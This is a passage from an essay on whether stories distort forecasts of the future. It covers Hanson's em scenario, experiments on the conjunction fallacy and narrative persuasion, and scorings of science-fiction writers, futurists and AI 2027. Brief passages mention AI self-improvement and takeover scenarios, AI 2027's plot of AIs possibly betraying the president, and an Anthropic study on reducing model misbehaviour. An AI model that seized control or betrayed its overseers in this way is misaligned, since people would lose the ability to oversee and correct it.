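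If Caplan is right, the forecasts depend heavily on one another. Suppose Hanson has a 50% chance of being right about who gets copied, and that 90% of his 200 forecasts are correct if he is right and 10% if he is wrong. On average, 100 forecasts would be correct, but the actual number would be close to either 180 or 20. A reader who judged each forecast separately would get the right average but wouldn't see that most of the forecasts could fail together.

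Hanson replied that he couldn't see how most of the details depended on whether ems were robot-like. Easy copying would still push wages down, signal delays would still limit how far apart fast ems could meet, and employers would still save money by training one worker and copying the result. He seems right about these examples, which depend mainly on costs and physics. Caplan's objection is stronger for the chapters on personality and culture. For instance, Hanson expects ems to be religious and married because he thinks people with those traits are more productive today. This might not be true of the people owners chose.

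All of these forecasts also depend on the defining assumptions, which can't be tested by judging the forecasts one by one. Alexander doubted that ems would stay hard to change. Researchers could experiment on thousands of copies of the same mind and restore any they damaged from a backup, so they might quickly learn to alter minds. The 15-kilometre limit would still apply to redesigned minds that reacted at the same speed, but findings about human workers might not.

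### Detail without a plot

Hanson wanted his scenario to sound less like a comic book or science fiction film and more like a history textbook or business casebook. Alexander thought he succeeded and described the style as a "professorial monotone". But to explain the book to his readers, Alexander invented a romance between a copy of Elon Musk and a copy of Taylor Swift, who meet in a bar and consult councils of their other copies about the relationship. People who know the scenario only through such retellings get characters that Hanson left out.

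A detailed scenario might persuade people more than it should, even without characters. Hanson told Fitch he worried that critics would say this about his book. His defence was that he had hardly relied on any of the details. That answers an objection to his logic, but readers may still find ems more likely after several hundred pages about their cities and careers.

Non-fiction may even have a disadvantage here. Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* argues that science fiction is openly guesswork, whereas futurists sell their guesses as predictions. This is unfair to Hanson, who calls many of his conclusions weak guesses. But a reader who would dismiss a claim in a novel may trust the same claim when it comes with a citation, even if the cited research, like the article on data centres, is about something else.

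Hanson also doubted the scenario in which an AI in a single laboratory rapidly improves itself and takes over the world, writing that it looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander objected that Hanson had added the villain and the lone genius. Without them, the claim is that some group, perhaps at a company or university, builds an AI that can improve its own code, and its intelligence then grows very quickly. Alexander found this no stranger than civilisation passing from humans to ems within a year or two. As with Skynet, a resemblance to fiction doesn't show that the scenario is unlikely.

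Baum thought Hanson might have gone too far in removing the story. He found the book useful as an encyclopedia but bogged down in details when read straight through, and he complained that Hanson waited until later chapters to explain how the em world begins. He suggested that a more story-like structure would be easier to read and, citing a 2015 study of how people respond to messages about risk, that it might also reduce some of readers' biases.

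## Experiments on whether stories change judgements of probability

Baum hoped that a story might reduce some of a reader's biases, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky assumed that stories pull people's estimates away from the truth, even when people know the stories are made up. Psychologists can test this assumption by giving people stories and then asking them questions. Such experiments can't show whether fiction is a biased sample of possible futures, or whether it is no evidence about them at all, because neither question depends on how readers react.

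The relevant experiments began in the 1970s. Most studied either forecasts without characters or stories that contained no predictions, and few used fiction about the distant future.

### Adding a cause to a forecast

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would also suspend relations, both in 1983. By the conjunction rule, the second probability can't be higher than the first, but the second group's estimate was on average more than three times as high.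 The forecasters made the same mistake on a question about oil, and 245 students in British Columbia made it on a question about a flood.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Estimate for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
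| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to estimate how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. That probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the two happening together. Another of their problems shows that the causal link matters. They told 115 students that a health survey had picked a man, Mr F., at random. Asked which was more probable, 58% chose "has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "has had a heart attack". When the age belonged to a different man, Mr G., only 29% of a new group made the equivalent mistake. Mr G.'s age doesn't help explain Mr F.'s heart attack, so it adds less to the story.

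Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another problem, 171 students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% among students whose list instead said "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". The psychologists observed that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people straight away. Novelists try to supply motives of this kind, and clear motives are high on Hanson's list of ways fiction differs from life.

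In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky pointed out that each group of forecasters saw only one of the two statements, so they could not have misunderstood it by contrasting it with the other. Someone who saw "suspension" next to "invasion and suspension" might take the first to mean suspension without an invasion.

A better objection is that reading about an invasion of Poland may have reminded the forecasters of a likely route to a crisis. Their estimate may then have been the sensible one, and the other group's too low. The added detail would be a small case of what Wei Dai called insight. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. The objection is not very convincing for professionals, though, because Poland's government had declared martial law seven months earlier, and they should hardly have needed reminding that there might be trouble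 there.

The effect was also modest. Participants answered on a nine-point scale whose lower options included 0.1% and 0.5%, so the Polish invasion moved the average forecaster by about one step. The invasion had the same effect as 1.7 bits of evidence, the unit Yudkowsky used, and the other two causes had the effect of less than one bit each. A bias of that size couldn't make a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence believable, but it would matter a lot for claims that people already take seriously. If the same factor applied to a claim that deserved a probability of 20%, an invented cause would raise the estimate to about 46%. The experiment can't show that this would happen, because the forecasters' average estimates were all below 1%.

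Far fewer participants made the error when Tversky and Kahneman added a detail that clashed with the rest of the description, such as a jazz hobby for a man who is bored by music. Spelling out the logic sometimes helps as well. In a betting problem about dice, 76% of 88 Stanford students picked the valid argument over an appealing but invalid one. Film audiences rarely get that kind of help, because they aren't shown the plot next to a shorter version of it and asked which is more probable.

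Tversky and Kahneman warned against relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities, partly because scenarios represent a plan's success better than its failure. A plan usually succeeds through one series of likely steps, which is easy to tell as a story, but it can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and a single story can't cover them all.

### Adding more scenarios

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of political forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the effects of scenario planning on experts. He had them work through scenarios for a country's future, such as Canada's, by splitting broad possibilities into more specific ones and thinking about how each might come about. The experts then judged each possibility more probable than before, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

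The experts most prone to this were those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters in his study, but their open-mindedness probably hurt them here, because people who readily imagine many different outcomes will find something plausible in every scenario.

When probabilities total more than 100%, forecasters can see that something has gone wrong, whereas a single story gives them no such sign. Forecasters can rescale the numbers, but that may not correct the error. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a country will break up and a 70% chance that it will hold together. She then reads four stories about each outcome and gives each story a probability of 20%, for a total of 160%. Rescaling lowers each story to 12.5%, so the four break-up stories now add up to 50%. Her estimate has risen by 20 percentage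 points because someone wrote as many stories about the break-up as about the alternative. If films affect people in the same way, the number of films about a future could matter as well as how vivid they are.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined the previous college football champions having either a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game.

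Some students also had to explain why the imagined event had happened, but their predictions didn't differ from those of students who had only imagined it. This suggests that the event seemed more likely because it had become easier to picture, as availability predicts, and not because students had thought of reasons for it. The effect isn't automatic, though. In the football experiment, imagining the season changed one forecast, but the two groups didn't differ on a closely related one, the team's season record.

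If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, then trying to picture something vague should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). They told students about a disease supposedly spreading on campus, giving some students symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms raised students' estimates of their chance of catching the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones lowered them.

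This suggests that forecasters who try to correct for good-story bias by imagining dull futures may find them so hard to picture that they judge them even less likely. Assigning a single probability to dull futures as a group avoids the problem, because it doesn't require picturing any of them.

Imagination can affect what people do as well as what they predict. In another experiment, homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) described evidence that people believe more strongly that an imagined event will happen in their own lives when it fits what they know about their lives, as well as when it is familiar and easy to imagine. Someone who pictures moving to Norway, for example, can check the idea against their job and savings. Nobody has comparable experience of a society of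 copied minds, so ease and familiarity might matter more in predictions about one, although these studies didn't test such events.

### False claims in short stories

None of these experiments used fiction, and the participants had no reason to think the events were invented. Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice did use fiction in a 1991 study. Their participants read a story whose characters treated some obviously false claims about the real world as true, for example that most forms of mental illness are contagious. When participants later judged such claims, they took longer than expected to reject the ones from the story.

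In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis reported that students resisted a story's false claims when it was set at their own university, but were more inclined to believe them when it was set at another. This would suggest that readers are less likely to resist false claims in fiction about the future, where every setting is unfamiliar. But when Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the work in 1999, they found that stories again shifted readers' beliefs towards the false claims, whichever university the story was set at.

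People also learn facts and errors from stories. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing claims about the world, some of them false, and then took a general knowledge test. People were more likely to give an answer, right or wrong, if they had read it in a story, and reading the story twice increased the effect. Participants knew that they were using the stories, but they also became more inclined to think they had known the answers before reading them, even the wrong ones. People who forget that a belief came from fiction can't discount it for that reason.

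In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories would contain errors, but the students relied on the errors just as much. Simplifying the stories to a sixth-grade reading level, to leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes, didn't help either. Making readers look for an error after every sentence reduced this reliance but didn't eliminate it. In a summary on the blog OnFiction, Dreyer (2013) reports that readers repeated about 5% of the errors they had already noticed.

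Dreyer took these results to mean that we disengage our critical capacities when we read fiction. The 5% supports a milder conclusion, because readers who noticed an error nearly always avoided repeating it. Their main difficulty was probably noticing errors. Readers can catch an error about a capital city by remembering the right answer, but they can't do this for a statement about what copied minds will earn, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

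It is reasonable to trust a novel on such matters, because novelists mostly get capital cities right and the experimenters planted the errors. Readers absorbed incidental facts rather than the plot, and none of them came to believe that the characters existed. According to *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, people have several mental processes that mostly keep fact and fiction apart but still let fictional information influence their real-world beliefs. If so, someone who watches a film about an enslaved copy might not come away expecting those events. They may be more likely to absorb what the film takes for granted, for instance that whoever makes a copy will own it.

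It isn't clear whether the effect fades. When Marsh and colleagues tested participants again a week later, the effect was strongest for questions they had already answered in the first session, so the first test may have reinforced those answers. In a 2007 experiment by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter, false claims in a story had a large effect on readers straight away and an even larger one two weeks later, perhaps because readers remembered the claims for longer than they remembered where they had read them. The experiment had 81 participants, a small sample for comparing two effects.

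### Absorption, and the size of the average effect

People who are absorbed in a story may question it less. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption "transportation", and in 2000 they published experiments on readers of a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl at a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied, and they noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Miall (2009) cites these experiments to support a philosopher's conjecture that learning whether a story really happened after you hear it doesn't change your emotion.

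The finding about labels supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that knowing a story is invented gives people little protection from its influence. The finding about absorption is weaker because the researchers mostly measured how absorbed people were instead of controlling it. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping.

Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) combined the results of experiments on narrative persuasion. Across 37 comparisons with more than 7,000 participants, reading or watching a story had a correlation of 0.17 with holding the beliefs it favoured. If you picked at random one person who had seen the story and one who hadn't, the first would hold the story's view more strongly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. There was little sign that true stories worked better than invented ones. An effect this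 size from a single short exposure could matter, since people see hundreds of films in a lifetime, but the effects of many films may not add up, and films with opposite messages may partly cancel out.

### Stories that explain the evidence

A story can also change what people conclude from evidence that is in front of them. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested this with small tables of data and one- or two-sentence explanations of them. Participants chose how often to pick blue or green, and earned more when an outcome came up "on" instead of "off". In one table there were four equally likely cases:

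- green, no symbol, off
- green, no symbol, on
- blue, no symbol, off
- blue, symbol, on

The outcome is on in half of the green cases and half of the blue ones, so the colour doesn't matter. Participants then read in a narrative that they should choose blue more often, because the symbol appears only with blue and the outcome is always on when the symbol appears. Both reasons are true, but the advice doesn't follow from them. Someone who believes that blue produces the symbol and the symbol produces the outcome will reason that blue brings the symbol half the time, and the outcome is then certain to be on. The other half of the time there is no symbol, and the outcome is on in one third of all cases without the symbol. Blue therefore appears to have a ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓, or two thirds, chance of turning the outcome on, while green, which never comes with the symbol, appears to have a one third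 chance.

Participants' choices moved in the direction this calculation predicts, although choosing one colour more often than the other cost them money. Many favoured blue even with a different table, in which blue succeeded one third of the time and green two thirds. When Charles and Kendall showed participants two narratives that gave opposite advice, the participants' choices tended to fall in between, and in a follow-up 92% gave some probability to both explanations. In an earlier version of the paper, Charles and Kendall (2023) reported a similar compromise when a narrative appeared beside an accurate summary of the data that stated the best choice. So a second story, or even an accurate summary, may weaken the first story's influence without eliminating it. Watching a cheerful film about uploads after a grim one would bring a viewer's estimate close to the truth only if the two films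 were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

The narratives had no characters and weren't meant to entertain. This makes the result more general, because it shows that a causal story can mislead people without suspense or sympathy. But the experiment doesn't measure how much a novelist's skill would add. Charles and Kendall mention two related studies by other economists. One found that people remember stories more easily than statistics, so stories influence their beliefs more. The other found that explanations of recent inflation changed how much inflation people expected. These expectations are real forecasts, although they cover only the next few years.

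Together, these experiments strongly suggest that people can't put a story aside just because they know someone made it up. They support the psychological claim for incidental facts and near-term events. But Bostrom's supposition was about which distant futures people find realistic, and the studies closest to that are mostly surveys about robots and uploading.

### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse them of using films to scare the public. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested the accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and described the results on the website Good Authority and in a paper for *International Studies Quarterly*. They varied whether the questions called the weapons killer robots. Before asking about the weapons, they also asked half the sample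 which science fiction films and series they had seen. They asked the other half afterwards, to find out whether a reminder of the films would change people's answers.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey experiment by Carpenter also found that the label didn't change people's opinions. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

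These are the most important negative results in this literature, and they count against the idea that mentioning *The Terminator* is enough to frighten people. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's claim, because a reminder doesn't give anyone a new story. If decades of films had already shaped what everybody expects of armed robots, one more mention would change nothing. The result for devoted viewers also needs to be replicated, because effects that appear only in part of a sample are more often due to chance. The survey measured opposition to the weapons, not how likely people thought any particular disaster was.

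### Approval and expectation of mind uploading

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons one by one and copy each to a computer, until his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. In all four studies, people who were keener on science fiction approved of the upload more. Interest and approval were both measured on seven-point scales, and in the three Finnish studies each extra point of interest was associated with 0.21 to 0.29 points more approval. The keenest fans would therefore be one or two points more approving than people with no interest in science fiction. In the American study, the association was about half as large.

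The association persisted when the researchers controlled for people's moral concern with purity, which correlated with condemning the scientist. But they didn't assign anyone to read science fiction, so they can't show that reading it caused the approval. People who already like the idea of leaving their bodies may seek out novels about it. The researchers did randomly vary other details, such as whether the mind went into a computer, an android or a chimpanzee, but these made no difference. Approval is also weak evidence of how probable people think uploading is, because someone can approve of it and think it will never work.

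For *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* (2025), Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 about mind uploading and terraforming (changing other planets so that people could live on them). Respondents used a four-step scale, from "very unlikely" (scored 0) to "very likely" (scored 3), to rate how likely people were to develop each technology.

People who watched more science fiction gave uploading a higher rating, but the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age, interest in science news and other differences. Feeling absorbed while watching was still associated with slightly higher ratings. People who were very absorbed rated uploading about 0.27 points higher than those who were not at all absorbed, while people who followed science news very closely rated it about 0.87 points higher than those who ignored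 it. If these associations were causal, science news would have raised expectations of uploading about three times as much as absorption in science fiction.

These results may not reflect cause and effect, as Brewer and Cuddy acknowledge, because they questioned everyone only once. Someone who already expects uploading may find films about it more absorbing and follow the news more closely. Still, the comparison counts somewhat against the view that Hollywood is mainly to blame for public expectations. News about uploading can also be speculative. Brewer and Cuddy quote a 2022 report in which Elon Musk said he thought it was possible to download the things that make us unique.

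People who watched more science fiction were also more likely to support developing uploading, although some of the genre's best-known portrayals of it are horrifying. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as virtual servants. The survey result suggests that viewers don't simply adopt the message of what they watch. They may remember the technology but not the warning, or the genre may attract people who like new technology however it is portrayed. The survey had no question about how owners would treat uploaded minds, so we can't tell from it whether viewers expect the cruelty they have seen on screen.

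In one German experiment, viewers of a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots than viewers of a different film, and this was associated with more willingness to buy or use one. The results still held two weeks later. A similar experiment could test Bostrom's supposition more directly than any of the surveys. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch either a film about copied minds or an equally long film about something else. Some weeks later, they would ask for the probabilities of a full list of futures, including dull ones, so that participants could raise one estimate only by lowering others.

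If the film's effect were as large as the average that Braddock and Dillard found, the researchers would need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were half that size, they would need more than 500 in each group. With either sample size, they would be measuring the effect of one film on people who have already seen many others.

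## How story-like forecasts have fared

Experiments can show that a story changed someone's estimate, but not whether the change made it less accurate. Testing that requires checking old forecasts against what happened. If fiction makes people's forecasts worse, forecasts that resemble fiction, or that come from fiction writers, should have been less accurate than sober ones.

### Three novelists' predictions

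In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a check of past forecasts in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who became famous for entertaining novels rather than for accurate predictions.

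The consultancy Arb Research gathered 475 files of the three men's books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and left out their fiction. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). Karnofsky then calculated hit rates for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding those marked in between.

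| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture | Difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky didn't publish the column on the economy and culture, but subtracting his technology figures from his totals gives it.

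Some of the correct forecasts are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected a 2014 World's Fair, which never took place, where visitors would watch ballet inside a slowly turning transparent cube. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people do business from Bali as easily as from London, though he had also expected robot explorers all over Mars by the early 1980s. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe, such as that nobody would travel in time.

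Karnofsky called the three collectively mediocre but not hopeless. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), Gavin Leech likewise judged them neither great nor terrible. Arb excluded the novels, so these scores measure how well the three writers forecast outside their fiction, not how often their plots came true. The scores are weak evidence against the idea that a career spent inventing plots harms a person's judgement.

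### How much depends on the scoring

Later in 2022 the programmer Dan Luu scored professional futurists and got far lower numbers. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid selecting people for their good or bad records, and found that many had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had earlier given Kurzweil 86% on the same list of predictions, counting 115 out of 147 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct.

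Luu thought Arb and Karnofsky had been too generous as well. Karnofsky left near misses out of the calculation, whereas Luu counted them as misses. Arb gave credit for claims that something "may well" happen, which no event could have proved false, and for claims that an existing trend would get somewhat stronger. It even marked a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport as correct.

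The treatment of near misses explains only part of the gap. If every ambiguous prediction and near miss counted as wrong, Clarke would still score 40%, Asimov 35% and Heinlein 28%. Stricter criteria for what counts as a prediction would lower these figures further, but Luu accepted that the three novelists had done significantly better than the futurists.

Luu attributes the low scores to the worst forecasters' habit of applying one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. This explanation doesn't involve plots. The better forecasters, such as the Microsoft executives who wrote internal memos about the internet in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. Luu chose them from memory, though, so the comparison can't show how often expertise leads to good forecasts.

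### Sober forecasters

Sober forecasts have had hit rates much like Asimov's and Clarke's. *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was one of the most respected works of professional futurism. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts later rated 100 of the book's forecasts on a five-point scale, and Karnofsky reports that about 45% counted as accurate. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and counts 33 of them (48%) as full hits.

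Forecasters with similar hit rates may differ in skill, because predicting next year is usually easier than predicting the next half-century. A hit rate also means little unless we know how surprising the predictions were. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. This is a good way to win bets, but someone using it will never predict a big change until that change is already very likely.

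The economist Simon Kuznets thought science fiction writers had come closer than economists to forecasting the future accurately, as the economic historian Robert Fogel recalled in Econlib (2006). According to Kuznets, economists in 1850 wrote that the progress of the last decade had been too great to continue, and economists at the end of the century wrote the same about the last fifty years. Fogel added more recent examples of excessive pessimism, including fears that food production wouldn't keep up with population. Between 1961 and 2000, the world's population doubled, but calories per person rose by 24%.

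In recounting the remark, Fogel names no novelists and gives no count. The remark also concerns only whether rapid growth would continue. Writers who like dramatic change will get that right whenever change is dramatic, even if they have no insight. The economists' mistake is more informative, because they were all wrong in the same direction. They seem to have shared a sense of how much progress was reasonable, a kind of bias that can affect people who never read novels.

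### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a good test of a forecast written as a story because its details are dated. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, grade it mainly by pace. At a pace of 75%, something that happens 12 months into the scenario takes 16 months in reality. In February 2026 they reported a pace of 65%, but that figure depended on how they averaged. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first to keep that topic from dominating. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

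The scenario's errors went in both directions. In the scenario, AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and the leading company earned $18 billion a year. The best actual score was 74.5%, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Respondents to an ordinary forecasting survey made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, and they expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did. Storytelling is therefore unlikely to have caused either error.

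In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may have come from the group dropping some older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores. Several of the clearest misses were political or social. The scenario had China's government merging its companies' AI projects and making computing power a priority by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario's biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI.

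The scenario also had one American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at two months or less. A small cast would tend to produce this kind of error in a story, but one case can't show that the format caused it.

Outsiders have reached broadly similar verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the scenario's mid-2025 predictions, the easiest to verify, to be about a month behind schedule. In April 2026 the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) classed 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, though only 14 (26%) were confirmed. Of the rest, four were behind and 22 were still emerging or not yet testable.

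The tracker's author noticed that dangers were arriving earlier than in the scenario, while most capabilities were arriving later. For example, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before the scenario's AI did.

These grades cover only the opening of the story. The theft of the American model, the struggle for control and the two endings all come in 2027 or later. Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, wrote that some passages reminded him of a thriller, such as one in which the president worries that the AIs may be about to betray him. The opening is more like an extrapolation of existing trends, so its success doesn't by itself show that the later plot is accurate. Measuring the pace of events doesn't test that plot either, because it assumes the events will happen and estimates only how soon.

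### Who underestimated AI

Bolder forecasters did better in the most recent broad comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected what they promised in six months to take between six and 18 months would have done well.

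| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
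| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were more optimistic than most other forecasters'. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue growth and somewhat overestimated the overall pace of progress, but Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

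Most rows of the table depend on how fast AI improved. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell between the two possibilities. The trend did last, but if it had faded, many of the same people would have looked sensible and *AI 2027* would have looked like a thriller. The comparison therefore provides much less independent evidence than its number of questions suggests. The same is true of Kuznets's novelists, who were right about a single trend. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, as most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

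### Dismissing a forecast because it sounds like fiction

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus may have had good reasons for doubting Schmidt, but the phrase doesn't include any.

While scoring predictions from the 1950s and 1960s, Leech "very often smirked" at one and then realised that it had come true under a different name. He thinks people don't notice when a ludicrous idea becomes ordinary. If so, they have little idea how many of the things around them once sounded absurd, and they will be too quick to reject the next idea that does.

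People can also doubt a story-like forecast for reasons they can state and check. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, recalls that its team studied the models behind *AI 2027* and found the scenario far-fetched. The team expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, it thought many of the specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality, and it began revising its forecasts. Because the team had written down why it expected delays, it could look for the reason that had failed, which it couldn't have done if it had rejected the scenario just for sounding like a film.

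Resemblance to fiction is weak evidence against a forecast, because novelists have imagined so many futures that almost any big change in technology resembles some story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the radical forecasts that come true resemble a well-known story, compared with 90% of those that fail. Noticing the resemblance should then lower a forecast's probability from 20% to about 18%. Lowering it to 1% would treat the resemblance as a refutation, which Bostrom's correction doesn't justify, since it removes only the confidence that stories had added.

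### What the record leaves open

Most people know science fiction's record from lists of successes. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits Clarke with predicting the iPad, Asimov online education and Douglas Adams ebooks. It also credits Ray Bradbury with predicting that we would reach Mars, though it acknowledges that only machines have. Lists like this leave out failed predictions, so they can't show how often the writers were right. As Luu points out, a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has an accuracy of 4%, but still has 20 successes to cite in the next book.

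Failed forecasts are easier to forget than successful ones, unless the writer talks about them. According to the Big Issue, Asimov recounted writing a story in which no climber would ever reach the summit of Everest, which a magazine published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay did so.

The same selection affects which forecasters get attention today. Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027* by recalling how well Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had matched the following years. That success deserves some weight, but if many people wrote scenarios in 2021, a few would match events fairly well by luck, and readers would hear mostly about those. The grading of *AI 2027* is better evidence because the scenario was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

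Scoring a fair sample of novels would remove the selection bias, but as *Why Science Fiction Usually Gets the Future Wrong* (2012) points out, many authors aren't trying to predict anything. They may want to entertain or to exaggerate something about the present. It would be unfair to count their inventions as failed forecasts, and just as misleading to count only the accurate ones as forecasts.

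Skill at predicting technology is also weak evidence of skill at predicting society. By Arb's figures, the three novelists together got 51% of their predictions about technology right, but only 35% of those about its effects on the economy or culture. *Futurism's Track Record*, which offers impressions from reading many old predictions, describes a similar pattern. Futurists have judged technical feasibility much better than respectable opinion, which has nearly always underestimated it, but they have often expected things too soon and have shown little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. A novelist who was right about video calls may therefore deserve some trust on whether engineers will copy minds, but much less on who will own the copies or how the owners will treat them.

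Some stories also influence what they describe, which makes any score harder to interpret. An engineer who loved a machine in a novel may set out to build it, making the novel look like an accurate forecast. Stories can affect AI models more directly, because companies train the models on text. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on stories about AIs behaving well helped to reduce the models' misbehaviour. The evidence for this effect came from the experiment, since the stories themselves were not observations of how any system had acted. Influence can also make a story less accurate, as when a warning leads people to prevent the disaster it describes. A forecaster can't predict a story's effect from its plot alone, because the effect depends on who reads it or which models train on it, and how they respond.

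## Copying and population growth among digital minds

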